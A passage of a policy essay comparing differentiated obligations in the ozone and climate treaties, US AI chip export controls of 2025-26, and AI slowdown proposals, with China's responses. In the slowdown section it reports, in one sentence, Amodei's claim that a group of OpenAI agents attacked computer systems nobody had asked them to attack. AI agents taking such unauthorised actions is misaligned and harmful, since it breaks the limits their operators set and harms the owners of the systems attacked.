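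In 1989 China proposed a fund, paid for entirely by industrial nations, that would supply substitutes for CFCs free of charge. India, which made its own CFCs, worried more about having to buy replacements from foreign companies that held the patents.

| What developing countries asked for | What the parties agreed in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Industrial countries should pay the full extra cost of complying | A Multilateral Fund pays "all agreed incremental costs", on top of other aid |
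| Substitute technology, free or guaranteed | Every practicable step to transfer it on "fair and most favourable conditions" |
| No duty to comply without help | Their compliance "will depend upon" finance and technology |
| Control of the fund by the treaty's members | A committee balanced between the two groups, and a majority of each needed in any vote |

The amended text published by the Ozone Secretariat attaches a procedure to the promise about compliance. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps may give notice that it cannot comply because the help was inadequate. The other parties cannot then begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and decided what to do. India's environment minister of state, Maneka Gandhi, told parliament that India's position on this point had been "largely accepted", according to the Rajya Sabha (1990) record. The procedure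 contains a relaxation condition, which is an event other than a date that loosens a restriction. In this case the event is the leading states' failure to provide enough help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no similar condition.

China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger concludes that the money and technology mattered most, though the threat of trade restrictions helped, especially with India. The timing partly supports this, since the 1987 text already included the restrictions and neither country joined until the fund existed. But the import bans only began to take effect in 1990, so the timing cannot fully separate the two causes.

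Neither country got everything it had been promised. Because the fund's mandate included the word "agreed", donors could bargain over each sum. India asked for 250 million dollars to close its CFC production and the World Bank estimated the cost at 179 million, but India settled for 82 million, according to India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole*. Technology was harder to obtain than money. Development Alternatives complained in *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* that Indian producers could not get a licence to make HFC-134a, a common substitute, and could not apply for conversion money without one. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the London meeting, had told Parliament at the time that governments could not guarantee to transfer technology "because they do not own the technology" (Hansard (1990)).

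Even so, the treaty's 198 parties have together phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's expert panel, TEAP, records 4.38 billion dollars approved for 10,363 projects in 144 developing countries. That averages about 30 million dollars per country over 35 years.

### Different baselines under the Kigali Amendment

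Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, in Kigali, the parties agreed to reduce HFCs too. Dialogue Earth describes how China, India and Brazil had earlier blocked the talks, with China arguing that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties and that developed countries should act first. By 2016 developed countries no longer dominated production, so the old division into two groups fitted less well, and the parties used four groups instead.

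| Group | Years that set the baseline | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011-13 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states | 2011-13 | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020-22 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran and seven Gulf or Middle Eastern states | 2024-26 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

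OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* sets out the baselines, which also include part of each country's earlier allowance for HCFCs, an older type of refrigerant. Developing countries add 65 per cent of that allowance, while most developed countries add only 15 per cent. Some developing countries got later dates than the rest because some substitutes work less well in very hot climates.

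For developing countries, the baseline years fell after the agreement. This let them keep growing, but it also gave them an incentive to use more in those years, because higher use would earn a higher limit for decades. A catch-up allowance for computing power based on future use would create the same incentive. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing, calls it a significant achievement that HFC use in developing countries peaked in 2022, before any limit applied to them. But 2022 was also the last baseline year for most of them, including China, so the figures also fit the possibility that some raised their use until it stopped counting.

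The amendment has 175 parties, and almost all of those with limits already in force have met their first target. Funding is now a greater worry. The expert panel put developing countries' needs for 2027 to 2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and only $360 million of that is new. This is the smallest new contribution since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. The other $335 million was left over from earlier years, which suggests that something besides a shortage of money is also slowing the work.

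### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The 1992 UN climate convention made the idea behind the ozone treaty a general principle. Under it, states should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. Differentiated obligations are duties under one treaty that vary with a state's wealth, capacity or past contribution to the problem.

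The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle through a fixed list. It gave 37 industrial countries and the European Community binding targets for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5 per cent below their 1990 emissions, and gave developing countries none. The ozone treaty had moved developing countries towards the same final limit as everyone else, but Kyoto set no date or income level at which a country would acquire a target. As a result, Ukraine had a target while Qatar, which was much richer, did not.

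On 25 July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign any climate agreement that bound developed countries without also setting scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators warned that developing countries' emissions were growing rapidly and that unequal treatment could harm American jobs and trade. President Clinton's administration signed Kyoto but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

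The resolution did not require equal cuts. A ceiling like the ozone treaty's 0.3 kilograms per person, which bound developing countries from the start, might have met its condition on commitments, though it probably would not have resolved the senators' concern about cost. Kyoto set no comparable limit for developing countries, so the senators' complaint about its design was reasonable, even if some of them would have opposed any climate treaty.

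The 2015 Paris Agreement instead lets each country choose its own target. The parties must submit a new, more ambitious pledge every five years, but the agreement doesn't require them to achieve it. Nearly every state joined. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 climate conference, counts 167 parties with new pledges. It puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their plans, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. The agreed goal is well below 2°C.

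In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate duties. The judges treated differentiation between states as a core principle for interpreting the climate treaties and tied it to states' past and present emissions as well as their current means. They also said that a country's status as developed or developing is not fixed. Limited means can reduce what is required of a state but do not exempt it from acting. The opinion is not binding, but it supports both sides of the old dispute. Under its reasoning, early emitters owe more, and a country that becomes rich cannot keep claiming the lighter duties of a poor one.

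### Ways of dividing a shrinking total

The ozone treaty didn't have to divide CFC use permanently among states because its final limit was zero. If a treaty allows some use to continue, states have to agree on how to divide it. Suppose a rich state has 100 people and emits 800 units a year, while a poor state has 300 people and emits 400. They agree to halve their combined emissions of 1,200 units.

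| Rule | Rich state | Poor state |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 400 | 200 |
| Equal shares per person | 150 | 450 |
| Historical responsibility | 0, with a debt | 600 |
| Contraction and convergence, halfway (total 900) | about 412 | about 488 |
| Contraction and convergence, at the end (total 600) | 150 | 450 |

Grandfathering gives the rich state six times as much per person, the same ratio as before. Philosophers have mostly dismissed it, but Luc Bovens defended a version in "A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights" (2011). John Locke held that people may take from what everyone shares if they leave enough, and as good, for others. Bovens argues that the first industrial countries built their economies on using the atmosphere when it seemed limitless, so their investment deserves some weight now that the atmosphere's capacity is scarce. This argument is reasonable for factories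 built in 1950 but much weaker for those built after 1990, when governments knew that the atmosphere could not absorb everyone's emissions. People have released more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since then.

Carl Knight gives a different reason in "Moderate Emissions Grandfathering" (2014). Cutting emissions to a given level usually burdens people in high-emitting countries more, because their homes, transport and jobs depend on fossil fuels. If two people are otherwise equally well off, the one with the heavier burden has a claim to extra help, which might include a larger share of emissions. But people in rich states are usually better off than people in poor ones, and their wealth can easily outweigh the heavier burden. Knight therefore thinks the argument works best for dividing emissions among rich countries.

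Equal shares per person rest on the idea that nobody has a better claim to the atmosphere than anybody else. Under this rule, the poor state could raise its emissions by an eighth, while the rich one would have to cut its emissions by more than four fifths or buy part of the poor state's share. The rule ignores differences in need, such as heating in cold countries. It also makes sense only for goods that individuals use. If applied to nuclear warheads, for example, it would entitle India to about four times as many as the United States.

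Under historical responsibility, past emissions also count toward each state's share. Suppose the rich state has already emitted 16,000 units and the poor state 4,000, and together they may emit another 12,000 over the next 20 years. Equal shares of all 32,000 would be 80 units per person, or 8,000 for the rich state. It has already emitted twice that, so it may emit nothing more and owes compensation for the excess 8,000. Opponents reply that most early emitters did not know of the harm and are now dead. Supporters can answer that the emitters' descendants still enjoy the wealth, though this justifies a payment more easily than an immediate end to emissions.

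Contraction and convergence, which the campaigner Aubrey Meyer and the Global Commons Institute developed in the 1990s, combines two of these rules. Total emissions shrink to a safe level, while each country's share moves gradually from its present level to an equal share per person. In the example, with a steady change over 20 years, the rich state has a quarter of the population but would still produce 48 per cent of total emissions during the transition. A late convergence date is therefore a temporary form of grandfathering.

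The arguments of Bovens and Knight seem to support little more than that. Past investment and the cost of change are reasons to give heavy users time to adjust, but these reasons weaken as old equipment wears out, so they do not justify a lasting freeze in place.

### Why leading states accepted the ozone terms

The United States readily accepted different duties for poorer countries in the ozone treaty but resisted them for climate, in large part because of cost. In "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. The ozone treaty would cost $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty, would cost $325 billion and bring benefits of $12 billion. The climate estimate was rough and included little of the damage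 that economists now expect, but it reflects what American officials could have believed at the time.

The gains were so large that paying poorer countries to join the ozone treaty was an easy choice. Britain first offered the fund 9 million dollars, rising to 15 million if other major consumers joined. Donors saw that the arrangement could be expensive if repeated elsewhere. At the London meeting, one large potential contributor said that nobody should treat the fund as a precedent, and the parties wrote a similar reservation into the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*.

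A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and several were developing substitutes that they expected to sell. Governments could regulate these companies and, by doing so, create a market for the substitutes. Fossil fuels had no ready replacement in 1997, and almost every business and household used them.

CFCs also gave a country little power over others, so letting India use more of them for ten years did not threaten anyone's position. Energy, by contrast, affects the cost of nearly everything a country makes. In the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the leading state complained that a treaty would help trailing states overtake it, which is nearly the reverse of the entrenchment objection.

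The Kigali Amendment helps to separate the effect of cost on agreement from that of rivalry, because by 2016 China was both a major rival of the United States and the largest producer of HFCs. In September 2022 the US Senate voted 96 to 0 that China should no longer count as a developing country under the treaty, then approved the amendment by 69 to 27 with China's later deadlines still in place. American chemical companies supported the amendment because they made the substitutes. Fear of a rival evidently did not prevent agreement when compliance cost little and leading firms stood to gain. Such fear might matter more for a technology that, unlike refrigerants, determines which state is stronger.

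### The five tests

The ozone treaty only partly meets the test of free consent. Its trade bans threatened states that refused to join, though they also stopped production from moving elsewhere. India and China still held out for several years and won real changes. The climate treaties do better on this test because they don't penalize states for staying out.

The ozone fund has a fairer procedure than any of the arms treaties because neither rich nor poor countries can outvote the other group. The ozone treaty's test of consumption per person also follows from its purpose, although one developing country complained in 1990 that its consumption left it between the two categories. Kyoto's list of countries was clear but hard to update as countries grew richer.

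The ozone treaty shares its burdens well because it gave developing countries extra time and money to reach the same limit as everyone else, though less technology than they wanted. The Kyoto Protocol put the burden on the countries most responsible for climate change but required no emissions cuts from fast-growing ones. Under the Paris Agreement, each country judges its own fair share, so a rich country can choose a small one.

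Patten told Parliament that chlorine in the atmosphere would have risen from 3.5 parts per billion to about 5.9 by 2040 under the 1987 terms, but would fall to about 3 under the London terms. Almost every country gained from that change. The climate treaties probably also leave most countries better off than no agreement would, but stronger treaties would have been better for the countries most exposed to warming.

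Developed countries have kept their promises better under the ozone treaty than under the climate treaties. Donors have financed the ozone fund for 35 years. Poorer states have a remedy if the money runs short, and some may use it because of the latest budget. In the climate talks, developed countries promised to provide 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 but first reached that sum in 2022. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

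## The American chip quotas of 2025

In January 2025 the United States limited most of the world's supply of AI chips on its own authority, whereas the parties to the ozone treaty had negotiated their limits with each other. Developers train and run AI models on large clusters of these chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. The United States had restricted sales to China since October 2022. A week before leaving office, President Joe Biden's administration extended the restrictions to almost every country through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion.

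Harithas (2025), writing for a Washington think tank, described how export restrictions on China and a few other countries had grown into a system that controlled who could import chips, how many, and where they could use them.

### Three groups of countries

The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divides the world as follows.

| Group | Members | Treatment of chip exports |
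|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan | No national quota |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Brazil and Singapore | A quota for each country |
| Restricted | China and other countries under American arms embargoes | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

The quotas used a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Each middle-group country could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. Once a country reached that limit, officials would refuse further licences. They would review the quotas for later years annually. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100 per cent.

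The White House estimated that 26.9 million TPP is equivalent to about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The other limits can be converted at the same rate.

| Limit | TPP (millions) | Advanced chips, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
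| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| The same country with full security assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The approved companies in the table's last three rows could come from the middle group if their governments had an arrangement with the United States. Their chips did not count towards the national quota, so by 2027 a single approved company could have had more than six times as many chips in a country as the basic quota allowed everyone else there combined.

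Companies from the favoured group could apply for a broader approval, which limited proportions instead of quantities. They could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with a million chips could have placed up to 250,000 across the middle group, including up to 70,000 in Brazil. This was close to a fixed ratio, because a company needed at least three chips in the favoured group for every one in the middle group.

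Approved companies also needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the favoured group. Officials would normally refuse to let companies from other countries obtain the weights of such models (the numbers a model learns in training). A middle-group country could still have used these models over the internet, but would have struggled to make or hold one.

### Why the United States wanted the quotas

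The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, warned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. According to Fortune (2025), the limits on the middle group of countries were mainly meant to stop China from getting American chips through third countries.

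The agency also cited a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science and technology. The White House (2025) wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". Leading states had usually presented their advantage as a side effect of a limit, but the United States declared that keeping its lead was one purpose of the quotas.

### Objections and the American defence

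The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 of the European Union's 27 members as covered by the quotas, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece. Members of the parliament objected that the rule split the EU's single market into tiers. The three Baltic governments, all American allies in NATO, made the same complaint in the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* and added that the rule could undermine their national AI industries.

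The European Commission called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" in its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the quotas could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers. China also objected, and a ministry said it "firmly opposes" the American restrictions, according to a headline in China Daily's *EU officials express concern over US restrictions on AI chip exports* (2025). Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to Clarke's *Europe joins protests against Bidens’ AI chip sales restrictions*.

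The Biden administration replied that the rule made licensing easier for both large and small orders. Its defenders could also point out that the quotas were generous and that a country could raise its quota by committing to better security. They are partly right, since fifty thousand advanced chips was far more than most middle-group countries were likely to buy by 2027, and approved companies could bring in many more.

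Every country subject to a quota had the same one, whatever its size. Malta could have had about one chip for every 11 people, and India one for every 29,000. The quota was also fixed for three years, while the United States could grow without limit. Suppose a country filled its quota at the start of 2025 and had no other source of chips. If American computing power doubled each year, the ratio of American computing power to that country's would be eight times as large by the end of 2027.

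The security commitments also came with political conditions. To win approval, a company had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, follow American rules on investment in China and let American officials inspect its records. Some of this was necessary to prevent smuggling, but the requirement to avoid Chinese chips had more to do with keeping customers away from Nvidia's Chinese competitors than with smuggling.

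### From quotas to licences

President Trump's administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. According to the law firm Steptoe, the administration claimed the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Officials did not formally repeal it. In November 2025, according to another law firm, Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government's auditor to decide whether the press release announcing the planned withdrawal was itself a rule.

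Policy towards China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions on China. It reversed the ban within months, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

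Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that while the 2025 rule was not enforced, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The administration acted on 16 November 2026, as Trump left to meet Chinese president Xi Jinping.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally repeals the quotas. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 chips at the White House's conversion rate. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to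 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

Singapore's government replied that it was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies that used it to evade other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times 2026, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*). It is unclear what that rejection can achieve, since the United States decides who gets a licence.

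For these five countries, the 2026 rule is in some ways harder to plan around than the quotas were. A Malaysian company would have known in 2025 roughly how many chips its country could import, but now it has to apply without knowing the limit. An American competitor building nearby does not have to apply. The United States can punish its own companies more easily than foreign ones if they let chips reach China, which is a reason to treat them differently. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage.

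### How an export control differs from an agreed freeze

An agreed freeze stops or at least limits the leading state too, while an export control leaves it free to keep growing. If the leader from the first section, which starts with 100 units and grows 1.5-fold a year, cuts off a trailing state that has 40 units and no other supplier, then after five years the leader has 759 units and the trailing state still has 40. The ratio has gone from 2.5 to 19, whereas a freeze in place would have kept it at 2.5.

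The trailing state can respond by building its own supply. If it grows by 30 per cent a year, it has about 149 units after five years and the ratio is only 5. It also no longer depends on the leader, which loses some leverage. A trailing state that had agreed to a freeze would be breaking its word by doing this, but one under an export control has made no promise and does nothing wrong by catching up.

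An export control is less objectionable than a freeze in one respect. The entrenchment objection is strongest when a rule forbids the trailing state from building what the leader may keep, and the chip quotas did not forbid India or China from building anything. A country is also usually free to decide what it sells. But the 2025 rule covered chips made abroad with American technology or software, so it restricted what Taiwanese factories could sell to Polish customers. The United States has also restricted exports of chip-making machines to China and got Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. A leader that withholds both the product and the tools for making it comes much closer to forbidding the trailing state from building it.

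### Whether the controls slowed China

Nobody enforced the quotas, so the evidence comes from the controls on China that began in 2022. Both detailed accounts below come from writers with a clear position in the dispute.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the controls worked. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and wants the controls to continue even during an AI slowdown. The paper cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies say the shortage of chips is a main constraint and blame the controls for it. Their statements are fairly good evidence, since they have little reason to make American policy look effective, though they may hope to persuade Washington to let them buy more chips.

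The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, argues that the controls failed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite them, and Huawei was working to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. The essay adds that China retaliated by restricting critical mineral exports and that the controls have obstructed cooperation on AI safety.

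Anthropic calls the chip controls "incredibly successful", yet it puts American models just "several months" ahead at a minimum. It attributes this small lead to Chinese companies getting around the controls and copying the abilities of American models by training on their answers. The reports of rented data centres support the claim that companies get around the controls. DeepSeek's success shows that a shortage of chips was not enough to keep a capable competitor far behind, but the controls may still have had an effect, because the company might have done better with more chips.

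The figures for Huawei are weaker evidence about Chinese chip-making than they seem, because its share can fall while its production grows quickly. If Nvidia's output tripled in a year and Huawei's grew by half, Huawei's share would fall from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. Anthropic points out that China was spending heavily on its own chips years before the controls, so it would have sought independence anyway. But the controls also sent Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which very likely helped it. The controls probably slowed Chinese AI by months more than years, and gave Chinese chip-makers a larger home market without yet enabling them to meet its demand. Whether the controls will have been worth it for the United States depends on how long the benefit to Chinese chip-makers takes to outweigh the slowdown.

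Anthropic thinks tighter controls could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. This wording plainly describes the aim that the entrenchment objection criticizes.

### The five tests

The quotas fail the test of free consent because none of the countries under them agreed to the limit. A government could negotiate for a higher quota, but only after the United States had imposed the lower one.

The procedure was clear but one-sided. The rule gave exact numbers and dates, and anyone could comment before companies had to comply. But the United States wrote the rule, sorted countries into groups and judged compliance. The aim of keeping chips from China hardly explains why Malta and India had the same quota, though it might explain a limit on countries with a record of smuggling.

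The quotas distributed burdens unfairly. The United States gave up no growth, although its companies lost some sales. Countries in the middle group got no compensation, since the reward for making security commitments was a looser version of the same limit.

The test of benefit gives different results for different countries. Poland could buy chips freely before the rule and would have been worse off under it. Some Gulf states already needed licences, so a quota within which officials would normally approve them may have been an improvement. India might have gained something from slower progress in China, its main rival. China would only have lost. The United States accepted no limit on itself, so the rule did not protect anyone from dangerous AI built there.

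The United States promised little in return for the quotas, so it had few promises to break. The larger problem was that nobody could rely on the policy. A government that began negotiating security assurances in January 2025 to get its quota raised would have found in May that the quota no longer existed, and eighteen months later it might have needed licences again. The quotas also had no end date, and they ended quickly only because the leading state reversed its policy.

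## AI slowdown proposals of 2025 and 2026 and how trailing states received them

The chip controls restricted other countries while American companies kept growing. In 2025 and 2026, several writers proposed slowing AI development itself, including in the United States. They disagreed about whether the United States should keep its lead.

### How far ahead the United States is

China is the closest trailing state, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap in test scores between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).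 Qi also cites a JPMorgan analysis that found two Chinese models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the best American ones and were free to download.

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. The forecast that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output at a small and shrinking fraction of Nvidia's. Feith (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and falling further behind. The United States also has more than ten times as many data centres as China, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), though this count ignores their size. Chinese companies can use more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also buy Nvidia chips and rent them abroad. Brookings, a Washington think tank, adds that they make up for some of the shortage by designing more efficient models.

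China's gap with the United States in test scores has narrowed, so a freeze on model quality would stop China just short of equality. But its gap in chip production is widening, so a freeze on computing power that also bound the United States would protect China from falling further behind. American officials who say the export controls are working therefore unintentionally give China a reason to want a freeze on computing power, while Chinese commentators who say their country is about to catch up give it a reason to refuse one.

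Other states are far behind. Scher and colleagues think the next country after China would need a couple of years to catch up. Judging by figures in an Indian proposal discussed below, India's language models had used about 10^23 FLOP by 2025, about a fortieth of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. (One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training measures a model's scale.)

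### A treaty that gives up the lead

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, proposed a draft treaty on AI development. The institute wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so China and the United States would both have to stop making models of a kind they had already built.

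The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies could no longer use their larger data centres to train larger models, and China could train models up to the same limit. But the ban covers only new training, so states could keep running the models they already had, just as states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept their results under the 1963 test ban. This exemption would matter little to China if its best models were only a few months behind. It would matter much more to India, which could never train models as large as those the U.S. and China had kept.

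India could also complain that it would need permission for each new model the size of its existing ones, which are already above 10^22 FLOP, although it could use ten times as much compute in its training runs before reaching the ceiling. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governed the treaty, and other states with enough power or leverage might join later. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions, and the coalition would "disrupt" projects to build superintelligence if it had to.

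The arrangement includes other countries because, if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would eventually reach the same dangerous point. It relies on a small council because one can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Members would get some compensation through security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Still, the draft mostly resolves the entrenchment objection for China in a way that gives India, Brazil and others good grounds to raise it.

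### A slowdown that keeps the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly, but not stop, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his plan, companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

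Amodei writes that pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead. He wants the US government to keep advanced chips and the machines for making them out of Chinese hands. He also wants it to stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He thinks such measures, if carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

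Amodei's plan depends on the controls. Bauschard explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. With a six-month lead, American companies could slow by six months in total, which would use up their lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, which would require a lead two to four times as large, or larger if any of it is to remain. Unless China agrees to slow down as well, the extra time has to come from holding China back. The year or two he wants is almost exactly the lead that Anthropic had hoped to lock in through tighter controls.

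*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the sequel published on 30 November, is clearer about his order of priorities. It supports coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. A leading state could use export controls as a bargaining chip, as the Reagan administration used its missiles in Europe, but only if it were willing to give them up in return for something, which Amodei does not offer to do.

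### A ceiling with room to catch up

The Indian analyst Sundeep Waslekar made the third proposal in May 2025, in an essay for NatStrat, an Indian research centre. The proposal is his own, not the Indian government's. The essay, which Founding Fuel reprinted as *India’s AI Gambit*, suggests that India rally poorer countries behind an agreement that no one may train a model with more than 10^28 FLOP. The limit would initially last ten years, with reviews every five. Waslekar calls this an inverse Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would restrict the leading states and leave the others free to grow.

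The ceiling is 100,000 times the computing India's models used and 10,000 times the limit in the MIRI draft. To reach it in ten years, India would have to multiply the size of its largest training run by about 3.2 every year. Waslekar himself expects money, energy, hardware and talent to hold India back more than any computing limit would. So India might still be well below the ceiling when the agreement came up for renewal.

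A ceiling that high may also do little for safety. DeepSeek could have increased its R1 training run 2,500-fold without exceeding it. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that better algorithms make models of a given scale more capable every year. If training becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, Waslekar's limit would permit everyone to train at that scale.

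| | MIRI draft treaty | Amodei's plan | Waslekar's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10^24 FLOP for new training | A slower pace, with no fixed ceiling | 10^28 FLOP for training |
| American lead over China | Stops growing and loses most of its value | Kept, and widened if possible | Can grow until American companies reach the ceiling |
| Room for India to grow | Tenfold, with permission | No limit of its own | 100,000-fold |
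| Who decides | The United States and China at first | Democratic governments and companies, then other governments | All parties, with expert checks |
| Duration | Until superintelligence is safe to build | Open | Ten years, then renewal |

### China's official position and its commentators

The Chinese government has said less about the slowdown than many reports suggest. On 14 September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered a question about Amodei's essay by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo as calling for "open and inclusive development of AI". In these remarks Guo neither accused the United States of trying to freeze its lead nor ruled out limits.

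On 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly of computing power. Stan mistakenly presents this statement as a reply to Amodei. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry was responding to American complaints that Chinese companies copied American models. The ministry also said that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI, and that China would take part on the basis of equality.

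The entrenchment objection came mainly from commentators in the state-backed newspaper Global Times. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" really aimed at curbing Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). On 13 September Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said the same day that Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese competitors that give their models away. Three days later Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that no company would really slow down itself.

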